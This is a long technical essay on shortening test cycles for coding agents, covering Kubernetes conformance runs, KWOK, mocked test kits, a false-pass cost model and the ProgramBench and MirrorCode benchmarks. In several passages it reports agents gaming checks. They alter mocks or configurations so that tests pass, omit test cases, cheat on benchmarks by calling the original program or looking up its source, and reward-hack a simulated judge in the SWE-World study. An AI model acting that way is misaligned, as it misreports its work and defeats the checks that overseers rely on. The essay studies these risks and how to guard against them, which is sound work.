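Vendors run the suite themselves, often with a tool called Sonobuoy, and send the logs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Under the foundation's rules, a run that skips or fails any conformance test doesn't count.

The developers of Cozystack, a platform for creating Kubernetes clusters, published the results of a test run from 19 August 2026. All 441 tests for Kubernetes 1.35 passed in 7,202.5 seconds, just over two hours, on a cluster with two worker machines. Each test took 16.3 seconds on average, probably much of it spent waiting for pods to start and stop.

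Some tests must run alone because they deliberately remove pods or restart parts of the cluster, which could break any test running at the same time. Cozystack's developers say this is why a certified run takes hours. It is probably only part of the reason, since most of the tests can run in parallel. In a log from the telecoms software project OPNFV, 343 of them ran across ten processes.

Kubernetes' guide describes two ways to run the suite: one test at a time, or the parallel tests first and then the serial ones. pkg.go.dev's *sonobuoy* (2024) documents a package that offers the second method as a "fast" alternative to the certified run. If 44 of the 441 tests had to run alone and each test took 16.3 seconds, ten workers would finish the other 397 in about 11 minutes, and the 44 would take another 12. That total of 23 minutes is less than a fifth of the measured time, provided the cluster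 can handle ten tests at once.

Failing tests can take much longer than passing ones. One conformance test waits for the cluster's database to discard old records. In Cozystack's default set-up this never happens, so the test runs until its time limit and then fails. An unfinished rewrite of Kubernetes could have hundreds of failures, and if 100 of them each waited five minutes, they would add more than eight hours to a serial run. The suite may be slowest at the start of a project, when agents have the most to fix.

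The suite labels its tests by area, such as networking or storage, so developers can also run a subset. According to jayunit100 (2022), a subset can take about 20 minutes, compared with perhaps two hours for the whole suite. Sonobuoy's *The Kubernetes End-To-End Testing Plugin* describes an even shorter mode that runs one simple test to check that the cluster responds.

Sonobuoy could mislead an agent in two ways. Its dry-run option, which helps developers check their test selection, runs no test code but reports every selected test as passing, so an agent that left it on could mistake the result for a real pass. Cozystack's developers also warn that the progress counter may show zero passes throughout a healthy run, so an agent watching it might stop the run needlessly. They recommend following the test log instead.

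### Rusternetes

Rusternetes, a rewrite of Kubernetes in Rust, aims to pass the conformance suite and publishes its results in numbered rounds. It passed about 40 of 441 tests in round 97 and 410 in round 159. The README doesn't say that coding agents wrote the code, so these results are better evidence about the suite than about agents.

Rusternetes gained about 370 tests in 62 rounds, or about six per round. If every round had been a full run at Cozystack's speed, the 62 rounds would have taken about 124 hours, more than five days of continuous testing. This estimate uses another project's run time and leaves out any extra waiting caused by failed tests.

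Rusternetes would still not qualify for certification with 93% of the tests passing. The last 31 tests could be harder than the earlier ones, just as the last 4% were for pgrust, the Postgres rewrite. The suite has also grown, from 215 conformance tests for Kubernetes 1.16, according to Sonobuoy's documentation, to 404 for version 1.31 and 441 for version 1.35 in Cozystack's runs.

### Replacing the database and the network

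To shorten the cycle further, developers can replace parts of the cluster with imitations. A Kubernetes cluster has these main parts:

- The **API server** receives requests from users and from the other parts of the cluster.
- The **database**, usually a program called etcd, stores the cluster's desired and actual state.
- The **scheduler** chooses a machine, or node, for each pod.
- The **controllers** compare the actual state with the desired one and correct the difference, for example by creating a missing pod.
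- The **kubelet**, a program on each node, starts the containers and reports their status.

The database, etcd, is the easiest part to replace. It saves each change to disk and often keeps copies on several machines. An in-memory store does neither, but it still has to number each change and notify the parts of the cluster that are watching for it.

With such a store, a test can catch an API server that lets an outdated request overwrite newer data, but it can't show whether data survives a power cut. The store must also discard old records, or the conformance test that waits for this will fail, as it does in Cozystack's default set-up. A genuine cluster can use a different database. As a commenter on Hacker News points out, the small Kubernetes distribution k3s can use SQLite, and the large cloud providers use their own databases.

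The next step is to put all the components in one process, where they call one another's functions instead of sending messages over a network. A test can then start a whole cluster by starting one program, and can catch a controller that creates two pods when the user asked for three.

But it can't catch faults in the connections between components. In an older conformance run on StarlingX, a cloud platform, 275 of 276 tests passed in 9,317 seconds. The tester suspected that the one failure occurred because a component had rejected a security certificate. Components in a single process don't need certificates to communicate, so such a fault couldn't appear there.

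### A cluster in a browser tab

Language models wrote almost all of webernetes, a simulated Kubernetes that runs inside a web page. Sam Rose of the networking company ngrok describes the two-month project in *I ported Kubernetes to the browser*. The nearly 100,000 lines of TypeScript include versions of the scheduler, the kubelet and several controllers. The model use from April to June 2026 would have cost about $4,300 at list prices.

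Rose wanted webernetes for teaching, so it runs imitation containers written in TypeScript. The official suite needs real containers, so Rose wrote 204 integration tests that run unchanged against both webernetes and a real k3s cluster. One creates a pod, waits for it to appear, deletes it and waits for it to disappear. When Rose finds a bug, Rose starts by writing a test that passes on k3s and fails on webernetes, which gives the model a clear target.

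There are also 1,855 unit tests, mostly translated from Kubernetes' own. While translating these, the model often left out test cases. When Rose asked why, its answer was sometimes that a case didn't apply, but usually that it had made a mistake. Missing cases can't fail, so the test results would not have revealed the omissions, but comparing the number of cases in the two versions would have, much as counting functions exposed the unfinished work in pgrust.

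The model also took shortcuts in the code. Kubernetes has several kinds of cache, each with its own rules for discarding old entries, and the model often replaced them with a simple table with no such rules. A short test could miss this, because the difference may appear only after the cache fills up or an entry expires. Rose found that reviewing every line against the original was the slowest part of the work.

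Rose gives no run times for the tests, so the project doesn't show how much faster a single-process cluster is than k3s. In the Hacker News discussion, Rose estimates that about 90% of the code comes directly from Kubernetes, while the network and the software that runs containers are imitations. Rose also expects webernetes to fall behind as Kubernetes changes.

### KWOK: real decisions, simulated machines

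KWOK, short for "Kubernetes WithOut Kubelet", keeps the real control plane (the API server, database, scheduler and controllers) and simulates the nodes. KWOK's *Architecture* describes how it does this by updating the status records that a kubelet would normally update. A simulated pod goes through these steps:

1. A test asks the API server to create a pod.
2. The real scheduler assigns the pod to a simulated node.
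3. On a real node, the kubelet would now download the program, start the container and report that it was running. KWOK only updates the pod's status to say so.
4. The controllers and the test read that status and respond as if the pod were running.

KWOK's website illustrates the limit with nginx, a common web server. A request to an nginx pod returns a web page on a real cluster but nothing on a simulated node, because no web server is running there.

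KWOK can therefore catch a scheduler that puts a pod on a node without enough memory, but not a container that crashes when it starts. By default, that container's pod would appear healthy and the test would falsely pass. Developers can configure simulated pods and nodes to fail, but only in ways they have thought of. Kubernetes' *Introducing KWOK* (2023) also warns that KWOK doesn't enforce security rules on simulated nodes, may differ from a kubelet in how it attaches storage, and approximates some behaviour with simple formulas.

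The KWOK website advertises thousands of nodes "in seconds" but lists a rate of 20 nodes or pods per second, so 1,000 nodes take 50 seconds. That is still fast for a cluster that would otherwise need 1,000 machines. KWOK can maintain 100,000 pods, but creating them would take about 83 minutes, so a test kit built for speed should use far fewer.

KWOK could help a team rewriting Kubernetes before they have written a new kubelet. It connects to an API server through the normal interface, so it could supply simulated nodes for a new API server and scheduler, as long as the new server follows that interface closely enough. The team could also replace one original component at a time, much as Carlini's harness mixed files compiled by GCC with files compiled by the agents' compiler.

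### NVIDIA's layers

NVIDIA's *Testing AICR* shows how one team combines these methods. AICR generates configurations for installing software on Kubernetes clusters with GPUs. Some of the guide's rules come from `CLAUDE.md`, the file Claude Code reads for project instructions, so coding agents probably work under the same rules.

The lightest tests are unit tests and end-to-end tests of AICR's command-line program, neither of which needs a cluster. Some integration tests start a real API server and etcd on the developer's machine, without any nodes. Others use Kind, which runs a complete cluster in Docker containers. KWOK tests use simulated GPU nodes, and health checks confirm that installed components have started. Final acceptance tests run on real GPU clusters. According to the guide, contributors should write a unit test if the code doesn't need the Kubernetes API. Otherwise, they should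 prefer KWOK or a health check over Kind, and Kind over real hardware.

The KWOK tests check that each configuration puts its pods on the intended nodes and works with six installation methods. For each proposed change, NVIDIA tests every general configuration with one method and uses a single configuration to test the other five. It runs every combination after changes are merged and every night.

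On a clean local cluster, the installation settles in about 30 seconds. The default time limit is 480 seconds because NVIDIA's shared test machines are less predictable. After three time-outs in a row, the script stops the whole run instead of waiting for each remaining configuration to time out.

Simulated nodes can also cause false failures. The kai-scheduler component may never finish installing because the installer waits for a health signal that KWOK doesn't produce. NVIDIA exempts that component by name in one comparison, which still fails if any other component is unfinished. This is safer than a general exception, which could let a run pass without comparing anything. If a configuration needs a type of GPU that the simulated nodes lack, the guide says to add it to the simulation and leave the configuration unchanged. An agent trying to get a test to pass could easily edit the configuration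 instead.

Tests of AICR's validator can also reach a real cluster by accident. Unless they use the `--no-cluster` option, they connect to whichever cluster the developer's machine is set up to use and create resources there. With the option on, the validator marks its cluster checks as skipped, so a test that looks only for failures would pass without checking the cluster.

Failed KWOK tests don't block a merge at NVIDIA. The simulation can't test how fast GPUs exchange data or run a model, so NVIDIA needs real hardware for those tests.

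| Layer | A fault it can catch | A fault it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A cache that never discards old entries | Two components that expect different data formats |
| In-memory store | An outdated request that overwrites newer data | Data lost in a power cut |
| All components in one process | A controller that creates too few pods | A rejected security certificate |
| KWOK | A pod placed on a node without a GPU | A container that crashes when it starts |
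| Real cluster on one machine | Program output missing from the logs | A broken cable between machines |
| Full conformance run | A program that behaves differently from the Kubernetes standard | Poor speed or weak security |
| Real GPU cluster | Slow data exchange between GPUs | A fault specific to a GPU model the cluster lacks |

If each cycle included five minutes of model time and a full certified conformance run, an agent could complete fewer than four cycles in eight hours. It could complete 19 with a 20-minute subset instead, or about 87 with NVIDIA's 30-second KWOK check if the cluster was already running. It could also use the KWOK check for six hours, completing about 65 cycles, and spend the other two hours on one full conformance run. Running the full suite overnight would leave the whole day for short cycles.

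## Building a mocked test kit and knowing when to trust it

Kubernetes has ready-made simulators such as KWOK, but most software has nothing similar, so a team that wants short cycles has to build its own mocked test kit. The team first times the official suite to find the dependency that slows it down. It then chooses where to cut off that dependency and replaces it with an imitation or a recording. Before an agent uses the kit, the team runs it on one implementation known to be right and several known to be wrong. After that, the team runs the official suite whenever code passes the kit, and turns every difference between the two results into a new test.

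An imaginary online shop illustrates the steps. Its official suite has 1,200 tests. Each test takes six seconds, including five and a half seconds waiting for a payment company's test server. The server handles one request at a time, so extra workers barely help, and a full run takes two hours.

### Finding the slow dependency and choosing where to cut

Timing the suite works best on a version of the software that passes. Failing tests often wait until they time out, as some do in the Kubernetes suite, which can make the wrong component look slow. In the shop, the payment server accounts for 110 of the 120 minutes. Without it, the tests would take ten minutes on one worker or about one minute on ten.

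The shop's developers could replace the shop's own payment function, the library that sends its requests over the network, or the payment server itself. Replacing the function is easiest, but then the code that builds the request and reads the answer never runs in the tests, so an agent could break it without any test failing. If they replace the server with a small local program, all of the shop's own code still runs, and each request adds only a few milliseconds. It also helps to replace a part whose interface has a written specification, because the specification lists what the replacement has to do.

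Tyk, a company that makes gateways (programs that pass requests between clients and servers), placed its mocks at such a boundary. Its gateway handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools. In Tyk's *Imagine, build, share*, a developer explains that every real MCP server was too complex, too dependent on earlier requests or too unreliable for automatic tests. The developer therefore wrote a mock server that follows the published specification, keeps its data in memory and starts in under a second. A mock client with no language model replaces the agent, so the tests run the real gateway between a predictable client and a predictable server.

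The mock server can also produce conditions that are hard to get from a real server on demand. One of its 15 tools responds after a chosen delay, and some of its addresses imitate a failing server. Another tool returns the details of the request it received, so a test can check what the gateway passed on. But real servers sometimes depart from the specification, and a mock built from the specification can't show how the gateway handles those departures. Tyk doesn't report how often the mock and real servers behave differently, or how much time the mock saves.

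### Imitating or recording

The shop's developers could make a recording by placing a small program between the shop and the payment server during one official run. This requires a dependency that runs, so it won't work for many mocks. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 83% of the tests with mocks dealt with dependencies that were hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. A team with a slow official suite does have a working dependency to record.

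A recording covers only the requests the shop made while the recorder was on. If an agent adds a field to the payment request, nothing in the recording matches, and the kit should stop with an error that shows the unmatched request. Returning the nearest recorded answer instead could easily produce a false pass.

A fake can answer new requests, but it has to copy more of the real behaviour. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the tests of ten open-source agent systems. They concluded that useful test set-ups have to respect the data structures, states and protocols of the real components. In the shop, a mock that ignored any of these would hide a different fault:

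- The real server expects amounts in cents. A mock that accepts any number would pass code that charges 12 cents for a $12 order.
- The real server refunds a payment only once. A stub that approves every refund would pass code that refunds the customer twice, while a fake that remembers past refunds would refuse the second.
- The shop must ask the bank to authorise a payment before collecting it. A mock that accepts the two requests in either order would pass code that reverses them.

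Xiong and colleagues used mutation testing to measure how well each project's tests catch faults in the parts of its scaffold that depend on the model's output. In mutation testing, a program inserts small faults into the code and counts how many make a test fail. The projects' tests caught 33.6% of the faults on average. The tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent, caught 70.9%. They share a set of reusable fakes, including imitation models that follow a script and local servers that imitate a model provider. OpenClaw's tests caught 53.2%. They also use many mocks, but OpenClaw's developers built them in a more ad hoc way.

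Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of the lines in question and OpenClaw's ran 57%. OpenClaw's tests caught a high share of the faults in the code they reached, so most of Kimi Code's advantage seems to come from reaching more of the code. This fits the researchers' explanation that a badly formed mock answer stops a test before it gets to the deeper code. However, the comparison covers only two projects, and OpenClaw has about five times as much code.

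The researchers then built HarnessTester, a tool that uses a language model to write tests. It instructs the model to follow the real components' formats and calling rules, and it can look up the real definition of any class or function it needs to imitate. Its tests detected 43 of 250 historical bugs, while those of the best general-purpose tool detected two. A team that asks an agent to write a kit can copy the idea with little effort by giving the agent the real definitions and some recorded answers.

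### Mocks that agents write for themselves

Agents already write many mocks without being asked for a kit. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. Agents also changed tests more often. Across all commits, about 8.1% of agent commits and 3.4% of non-agent commits added mocks to tests.

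Some of that gap comes from differences between projects. Within the 179 projects where agents were most active, the typical share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the researchers classify as a small effect. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the figures were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. The study found mocks by searching for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names in the code, so it measures how common mocks are but does not measure their quality.

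Ning and colleagues did measure quality. They removed the mocks from 165 sets of tests for Java and Python projects, asked models and agents to write them again, and compared the results with the originals. The three agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) used DeepSeek-v4-pro and had five minutes per task. The agents could run the tests while they worked, but the researchers had removed the code of the real dependencies.

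When an agent finished in time, its tests almost always ran and passed, but its stubs often differed from the originals. In Python, the agents' stubs had an F1 of 49%, a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect items. The agents reproduced 44–46% of the reference stubs, while the same model without an agent scaffold reproduced 63%. In Java, the agents averaged an F1 of 69%, against 62% for the six models without a scaffold.

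A stub can differ from the reference and still be reasonable, so these scores probably overstate the number of real mistakes. They still point to a risk, because an agent that reruns a test until it passes can change the mock to suit the code, and the test will pass even if the real dependency behaves differently. Ning and colleagues also tried limits of one and ten minutes, and found that longer runs gave more tests that ran but no more faithful mocks.

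A kit therefore needs protection from the agent that uses it. One agent or person can write the mocks from the specification and the recordings, and the agent that writes the product code can have permission to run but not edit them. Hora and Robbes also recommend putting rules about mocks in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`.

### Testing the kit on right and wrong programs

Like Grit's test harness, the kit needs checking against a program known to be correct. For a rewrite, that program is the original. For the shop, it could be the version now in use, if that version passes the official suite.

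For the wrong implementations, old versions with known bugs are useful because those bugs really happened. The developers can also insert faults on purpose. Ning and colleagues used five kinds, all concerning how a program uses its dependencies. In the shop, these would be:

- sending the same payment request twice
- sending the wrong amount
- leaving out the request that records the sale
- adding a request that should never happen, such as deleting the order
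- collecting the money before the bank has authorised it

Such faults don't always change the final answer. In an example from the same study, a program should retry a card payment only if the bank's server times out. The mock bank times out on the first request and approves the second. A faulty version of the program sends a third request but still reports that the payment succeeded. It would pass a test that checks only the result, but fail one that also requires exactly two requests.

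Trying a kit on a handful of wrong versions is better than not checking it at all, but can't show that it misses few faults. If the kit catches ten out of ten randomly chosen faults, it could still miss up to about 26% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence. After 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. Mutation testing tools can produce hundreds of wrong versions automatically, and a kit that runs in a minute can test 300 of them in five hours.

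### What false passes cost

A kit saves time on every cycle but loses some of it whenever the official suite rejects code that the kit passed. Let F be the time for one official run, m the time for one kit run and e the time the agent takes to edit the code. Suppose a change needs n cycles to pass the kit, and the official suite then rejects it with probability q.

One round consists of n cycles with the kit and one official run, so it takes n(m + e) + F. If the kit's pass was false, the agent needs another round. The expected number of rounds is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). This gives:

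**Expected time with the kit ≈ (n(m + e) + F) / (1 − q)**

**Time with the official suite alone = n(F + e)**

In the shop, F is 120 minutes and m is one minute. If the agent edits for five minutes per cycle, needs six cycles, and a quarter of the kit's passes are false (q = 0.25), the kit cuts the expected time from 750 minutes to 208. The kit stops saving time only when q reaches about 0.79.

| Official run | Cycles per change | Official suite alone | With the kit, q = 0.25 | Kit stops paying at |
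|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | 6 | 750 min | 208 min | q = 0.79 |
| 120 min | 2 | 250 min | 176 min | q = 0.47 |
| 120 min | 1 | 125 min | 168 min | never pays |
| 10 min | 6 | 90 min | 61 min | q = 0.49 |
| 2 min | 6 | 42 min | 51 min | q = 0.10 |

A kit is most useful when the official suite is slow and the agent needs many attempts. It can't help an agent that gets the change right the first time, because the official run has to happen anyway. For a suite that takes two minutes, even a fairly reliable kit wastes time.

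Once the kit runs in about a minute, making it more faithful saves more time than making it faster. In the shop, cutting the kit's run from one minute to one second would lower the expected time per change from 208 minutes to 200, while cutting q from 0.25 to 0.10 would lower it to 173. Speed matters more when the run is long. A 20-minute subset of the official suite would take 270 minutes per change even if it never gave a false pass, compared with 208 for the one-minute kit.

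The formula assumes that each false pass requires a full new round of n cycles. This is pessimistic, since after a false pass the agent has a specific failure to repair. If each repair took only two cycles, the expected time would be 200 minutes. This is not much less than the formula gives, because the extra official run takes up most of the time that a false pass adds.

The formula also assumes that rounds are independent. If the kit can't detect a certain kind of mistake and the agent keeps making it, one false pass makes the next more likely. Adding a test after each disagreement makes further false passes less likely, at least for that mistake.

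The value of q depends on the agent as well as the kit. Suppose the kit catches 70% of wrong versions and passes every right one. If half the versions it tests are wrong, 23% of its passes are false. If 90% are wrong, 73% of its passes are false, which is close to the point where the kit stops saving time. A pass from the same kit is therefore less reliable when the agent is weaker or the task is harder.

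A team can estimate q by counting how many versions that pass the kit then fail the official suite. If five of the first 20 fail, q is about 0.25, with a 95% range of roughly 0.09 to 0.49. Even the top of that range is well below 0.79, so 20 official runs would be enough to show that the shop's kit saves time.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to build the kit. If that takes 40 hours, the shop recovers the time on the fifth change, because each change saves about nine hours. With a ten-minute official suite, each change saves about 29 minutes, so recovering the 40 hours would take 84 changes.

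### Disagreements and drift

When the kit passes and the official suite fails, developers first need to try to reproduce the failure in the kit. Sometimes the kit only lacks a test case. At other times the mock gives the wrong answer, and developers need to correct it before a new test can fail for the same reason as the official one. The kit cannot reproduce some faults, such as a rejected security certificate when it has no network. Developers can put the official tests that catch these faults in a short list and run it on the real components more often than the full suite.

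The kit can also fail correct code. If the official suite runs only after the kit passes, nobody discovers the error, and the agent may spend hours changing code that already works. The team should therefore also run the official suite when an agent has failed the same kit test several times, and perhaps every night regardless, to find kit tests that wrongly fail code the official tests pass.

Drift is the growing difference between a mock and the component it imitates. If the payment company renamed a field in its responses and the mock kept the old name, the shop's tests would still pass but its payments would fail. Hora and Robbes mention this as a general danger of mocks, since they don't update automatically when the real code changes.

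The usual way to check a mock is to run the same tests on it and on the real component, as webernetes does by sharing integration tests with a real Kubernetes cluster. The tests send the same requests to both and compare the answers, ignoring details that are bound to differ, such as dates. They don't run the product code, so the agent's changes to that code can't cause a difference.

How often to run the shared cases depends on how often the real component changes. Suppose it changes 20 times a year in ways that affect the mock. With monthly runs, each difference goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so the kit contains an average of 0.8 unnoticed differences. With nightly runs, that number falls to about 0.03. The shared cases can be slow, since the agent doesn't have to wait for them.

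### Real services instead of mocks

Signadot's *AI Code Testing for Cloud-Native Systems* argues that in large systems, where dozens of services depend on one another, agents should skip mocks and use the real services from the start. Signadot has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells test environments that run an agent's changed service inside an existing Kubernetes cluster, next to the real versions of everything else.

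The strongest part of the argument concerns agents that write both the code and the mocks. If an agent misunderstands a service, it can put the same misunderstanding into both, and its tests will pass. The low stub scores that Ning and colleagues measured suggest that this is a realistic worry. Signadot gives three examples of what mocks miss:

- another team changes a service's data format and nobody updates the mock
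- a service starts producing a side effect, such as a new event, that the mock doesn't have
- a retry loop works with an in-memory stub but gets stuck with the real service

The format change is drift, and so is the side effect if the service gained it after someone wrote the mock. Regularly comparing the mock with the real component can catch both. The retry loop is harder to catch because the stub never had realistic timing, and comparing only the responses wouldn't reveal that.

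Signadot also says that tests have to finish in seconds and that the agent must be able to start them itself. One reason it gives for rejecting 20-minute runs is that an agent may lose track of the problem while it waits, which seems doubtful because a model does nothing between a command and its result. Short runs are still worth having because they save time. Signadot says its environments start in seconds, but it doesn't publish measurements of complete test runs or counts of the faults they catch.

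Unlike real services, mocks can time out or fail on command, and they don't carry over data from other people's tests. Tyk's developer tried real servers first and gave up on them for automated tests.

By the formula, tests on real services would be a better choice for the shop than the one-minute kit if they gave a false pass only 5% of the time and a run took less than about eight minutes. The expected time per change would be 171 minutes with two-minute runs and 221 with ten-minute runs, compared with 208 for the kit.

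A team can also use both in turn. The agent uses the mocked kit for ordinary cycles, tests on the real services when the kit passes, and runs the official suite when both pass. If the tests on real services take ten minutes and catch four out of five of the kit's false passes, the expected time is 189 minutes. This is shorter than with either the kit or the real services alone, because the ten-minute run happens once per round and prevents most of the wasted two-hour runs. These numbers are hypothetical, but a team could substitute its own.

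### Predicting test results without running the code

A mocked test kit imitates a few slow components but still runs the product's own code. In simulated execution, a language model instead reads the code and predicts what would happen if it ran. Researchers mainly want this for training coding models, which requires judging huge numbers of attempts, often for projects whose software is hard to install.

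Models have become fairly good at predicting the output of small programs. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded how Python programs ran line by line, had a language model explain the records in plain English, and trained models on the explanations. They then rewarded the models for predicting outputs correctly. On solutions to programming contest problems from two collections, CWM, a model that Meta released in 2025, predicted 57.7% and 68.6% of the outputs correctly. A version trained only to predict outputs reached 85.0% and 88.6%, and one trained both to write solutions and to predict their outputs reached 80.2% and 86.5%.

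Even 85% accuracy per prediction is low for a test suite. If the errors are independent, a model with that accuracy predicts all of ten tests correctly only about 20% of the time. Rough predictions are still useful for choosing among several solutions. When Maimon and colleagues had a model pick whichever of its own solutions it predicted would pass the most tests, the share of correct answers rose by up to 5.5 percentage points.

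A whole project is harder because the behaviour of one line can depend on another file. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. Two patches both seemed to print the last two digits of a year, but one crashed because it called `format`, which a Django file had redefined to accept only dates. A model that assumed `format` was the ordinary Python function judged the patches equivalent. It found the difference when the researchers required it to trace each function call and cite its evidence.

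With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 93% of 200 patches, half of them correct, without running any project code. It had the tests and a patch known to be correct, which makes the job much easier. Comparing the text of each patch with the known correct one gave 73% accuracy. When the model was wrong, it had usually failed to follow a function call, guessed what an outside library did from its name, or noticed a difference and dismissed it.

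Developers normally have no correct patch to compare with. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well models could judge a proposed patch given only the code, the tests and, for one of two benchmarks, a written specification. The paper's scaffold accepts a verdict only after the model has filed evidence for each part of it. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 71% of the time on both benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. Without the scaffold, weaker models accepted almost every patch, and GLM-5's accuracy was close to 50%.

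The important figure for comparison with a mocked kit is the share of predicted passes that are false. The scores from He and colleagues imply that about 35% of the patches Opus 4.8 accepted had failed their tests. If each prediction takes one minute, q = 0.35 in the shop's formula gives an expected time of 240 minutes, still far less than 750 minutes. But half of the patches in these benchmarks were wrong, and q would be higher for an agent that is wrong more often.

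Other researchers train models specifically for this job. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that writes two to four questions about a patch and sends helper agents to find the answers in the project's files. Given a correct patch and a wrong one, it scores the correct one higher 81% of the time on Python projects and 72% on a set of projects in several languages. It also needs a reference patch. Zeng and colleagues report that strong models solved 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks when they had to work without the project's own software environment, so real execution still helps them.

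*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing one agent on real and imitated tests. The agent reads and edits files normally, but when it runs a program or a test, a language model makes up the output. On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent solved 68.4% of the 500 tasks with real output and 60.2% with output from the best simulator. A second model predicted the result of the final tests with 77% accuracy, and 22% of the passes it predicted were actually failures. Both models were given the correct fix, but the agent wasn't.

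In one run, Sun and colleagues trained the agent against a version of the second model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent began to submit short, invalid solutions that the second model marked as correct. This is reward hacking, and a mocked kit that often gives false passes could encourage it in any agent that learns from the kit's results.

Sun and colleagues don't report how long the agent took with real and simulated output. None of these studies or companies timed the same agent on both an official suite and a mocked version of it, so the shop's savings are calculations. To measure them, researchers would need to give the same agent the same tasks under both set-ups, check its final work with the official suite, and record the total time and every false pass.

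## ProgramBench and MirrorCode: rebuilding programs without tests and with them

The agents that rewrote Git and Postgres could read the original source code and run their official test suites. In two benchmarks from 2026, agents have to recreate an existing program without its source, by running it and reading its documentation. ProgramBench gives them no tests, while MirrorCode lets them run about two thirds of its tests.

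### What each benchmark gives the agent

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, into tasks. The agent gets the user documentation and a finished program, which it can run but not read. It can write its copy in any language. John Yang told Snorkel AI that Anthropic's C compiler was one of the inspirations for the benchmark.

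*MirrorCode* describes the second benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark's 25 programs come from areas such as bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The agent gets the same materials as in ProgramBench, plus a set of tests and a tool to run them.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
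| Original program and documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Source code or internet access | No | No |
| Tests the agent can run | None | 66% on average |
| Needed to solve a task | Pass every held-out test | Pass every test, visible and held-out |
| Limits per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 7 days and 10 billion tokens (leaderboard) |

In both benchmarks, the agent can run the original program to see the correct output for a command, but it has to think of the command first. MirrorCode's visible tests also show which commands matter.

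Another agent, which can read the source, writes ProgramBench's tests. It measures which lines of the program the tests run, then adds more tests to reach the missing lines. Yang and colleagues keep a test only if the original program passes it every time and a dummy program fails it. An automatic check also flags weak tests, such as those that look only at whether the program exited normally. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average without this check and 3.7% with it.

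An agent could cheat by passing each command to the original program, as some early code in Grit did. To prevent this, Epoch AI scores the agent's code in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original. Held-out tests guard against another shortcut, storing the answers to the visible tests in a table.

Both benchmarks block internet access because agents could use it to look up the source code. When Yang and colleagues allowed access as an experiment, a majority of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20–36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks, so detecting cheating afterwards could not reliably have replaced blocking access.

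### ProgramBench's scores

When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested solved any of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of the tasks.

A task counts as solved only if the copy passes every test, which is a strict requirement because the median task has 770. If a copy had a 99% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass them all only about once in 2,300 attempts. For an even chance of passing them all, it would need a 99.91% chance on each test. Real failures tend to cluster around the same faults, so the actual odds are better than these figures suggest.

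A week after the release, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task. It solved the task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

By late August, public entries had improved greatly on the easier programs. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) lists the best public score for each of the 200 tasks. The best score was at least 95% on 49 tasks, including 100% on two, but only 8.1% on FFmpeg. These scores come from different models, so no single model did this well. Mercor's *ProgramBench*, a separate leaderboard covering 100 tasks, showed a top score of 4.3% that month.

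AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026), part of a directory of AI models, gave a much higher score of 87.6% on 1 September to a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with a million-token context window. This is probably the average share of tests passed, because days earlier all the public entries together had perfect scores on only two tasks.

### Can an agent find everything the tests check?

A forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, argues that some tests check behaviour an agent has no reasonable way to discover. In an extreme case, a program might behave differently only when it receives a secret string, which an agent that can't read the code would have to guess.

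The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. The tests use two seqtk subcommands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. This is plausible because ProgramBench's test-writing agent can see the source and tries to reach every line, so it has a reason to test obscure features that the agent rebuilding the program may not know about.

Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found none that tested options or subcommands missing from the documentation. They also argue that an agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the tested command on the original program, but that doesn't help if the agent doesn't know the command exists. If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case.

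Even one such test would make a perfect score on seqtk almost impossible, but agents have solved other tasks in the benchmark. Hidden behaviour also can't easily explain why so few copies passed 95% of the tests at release, because it would have to account for more than 5% of the tests on most tasks. The best public score on seqtk was 81.4% in August, which could reflect the hidden subcommands, ordinary mistakes or both.

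A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that one task ignored 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, because the original program failed them. This is less serious because an ignored test can't affect the score.

Yang told Snorkel AI that people had also called SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of bug reports, impossible when it came out. Models later became good at it, so early scores of zero don't prove that a benchmark can't be solved. But this doesn't answer the complaint about hidden commands.

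### MirrorCode and runs that last for days

In MirrorCode's best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

Gotree remains unsolved because the benchmark requires a copy to pass every test. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI considers this nearly perfect.

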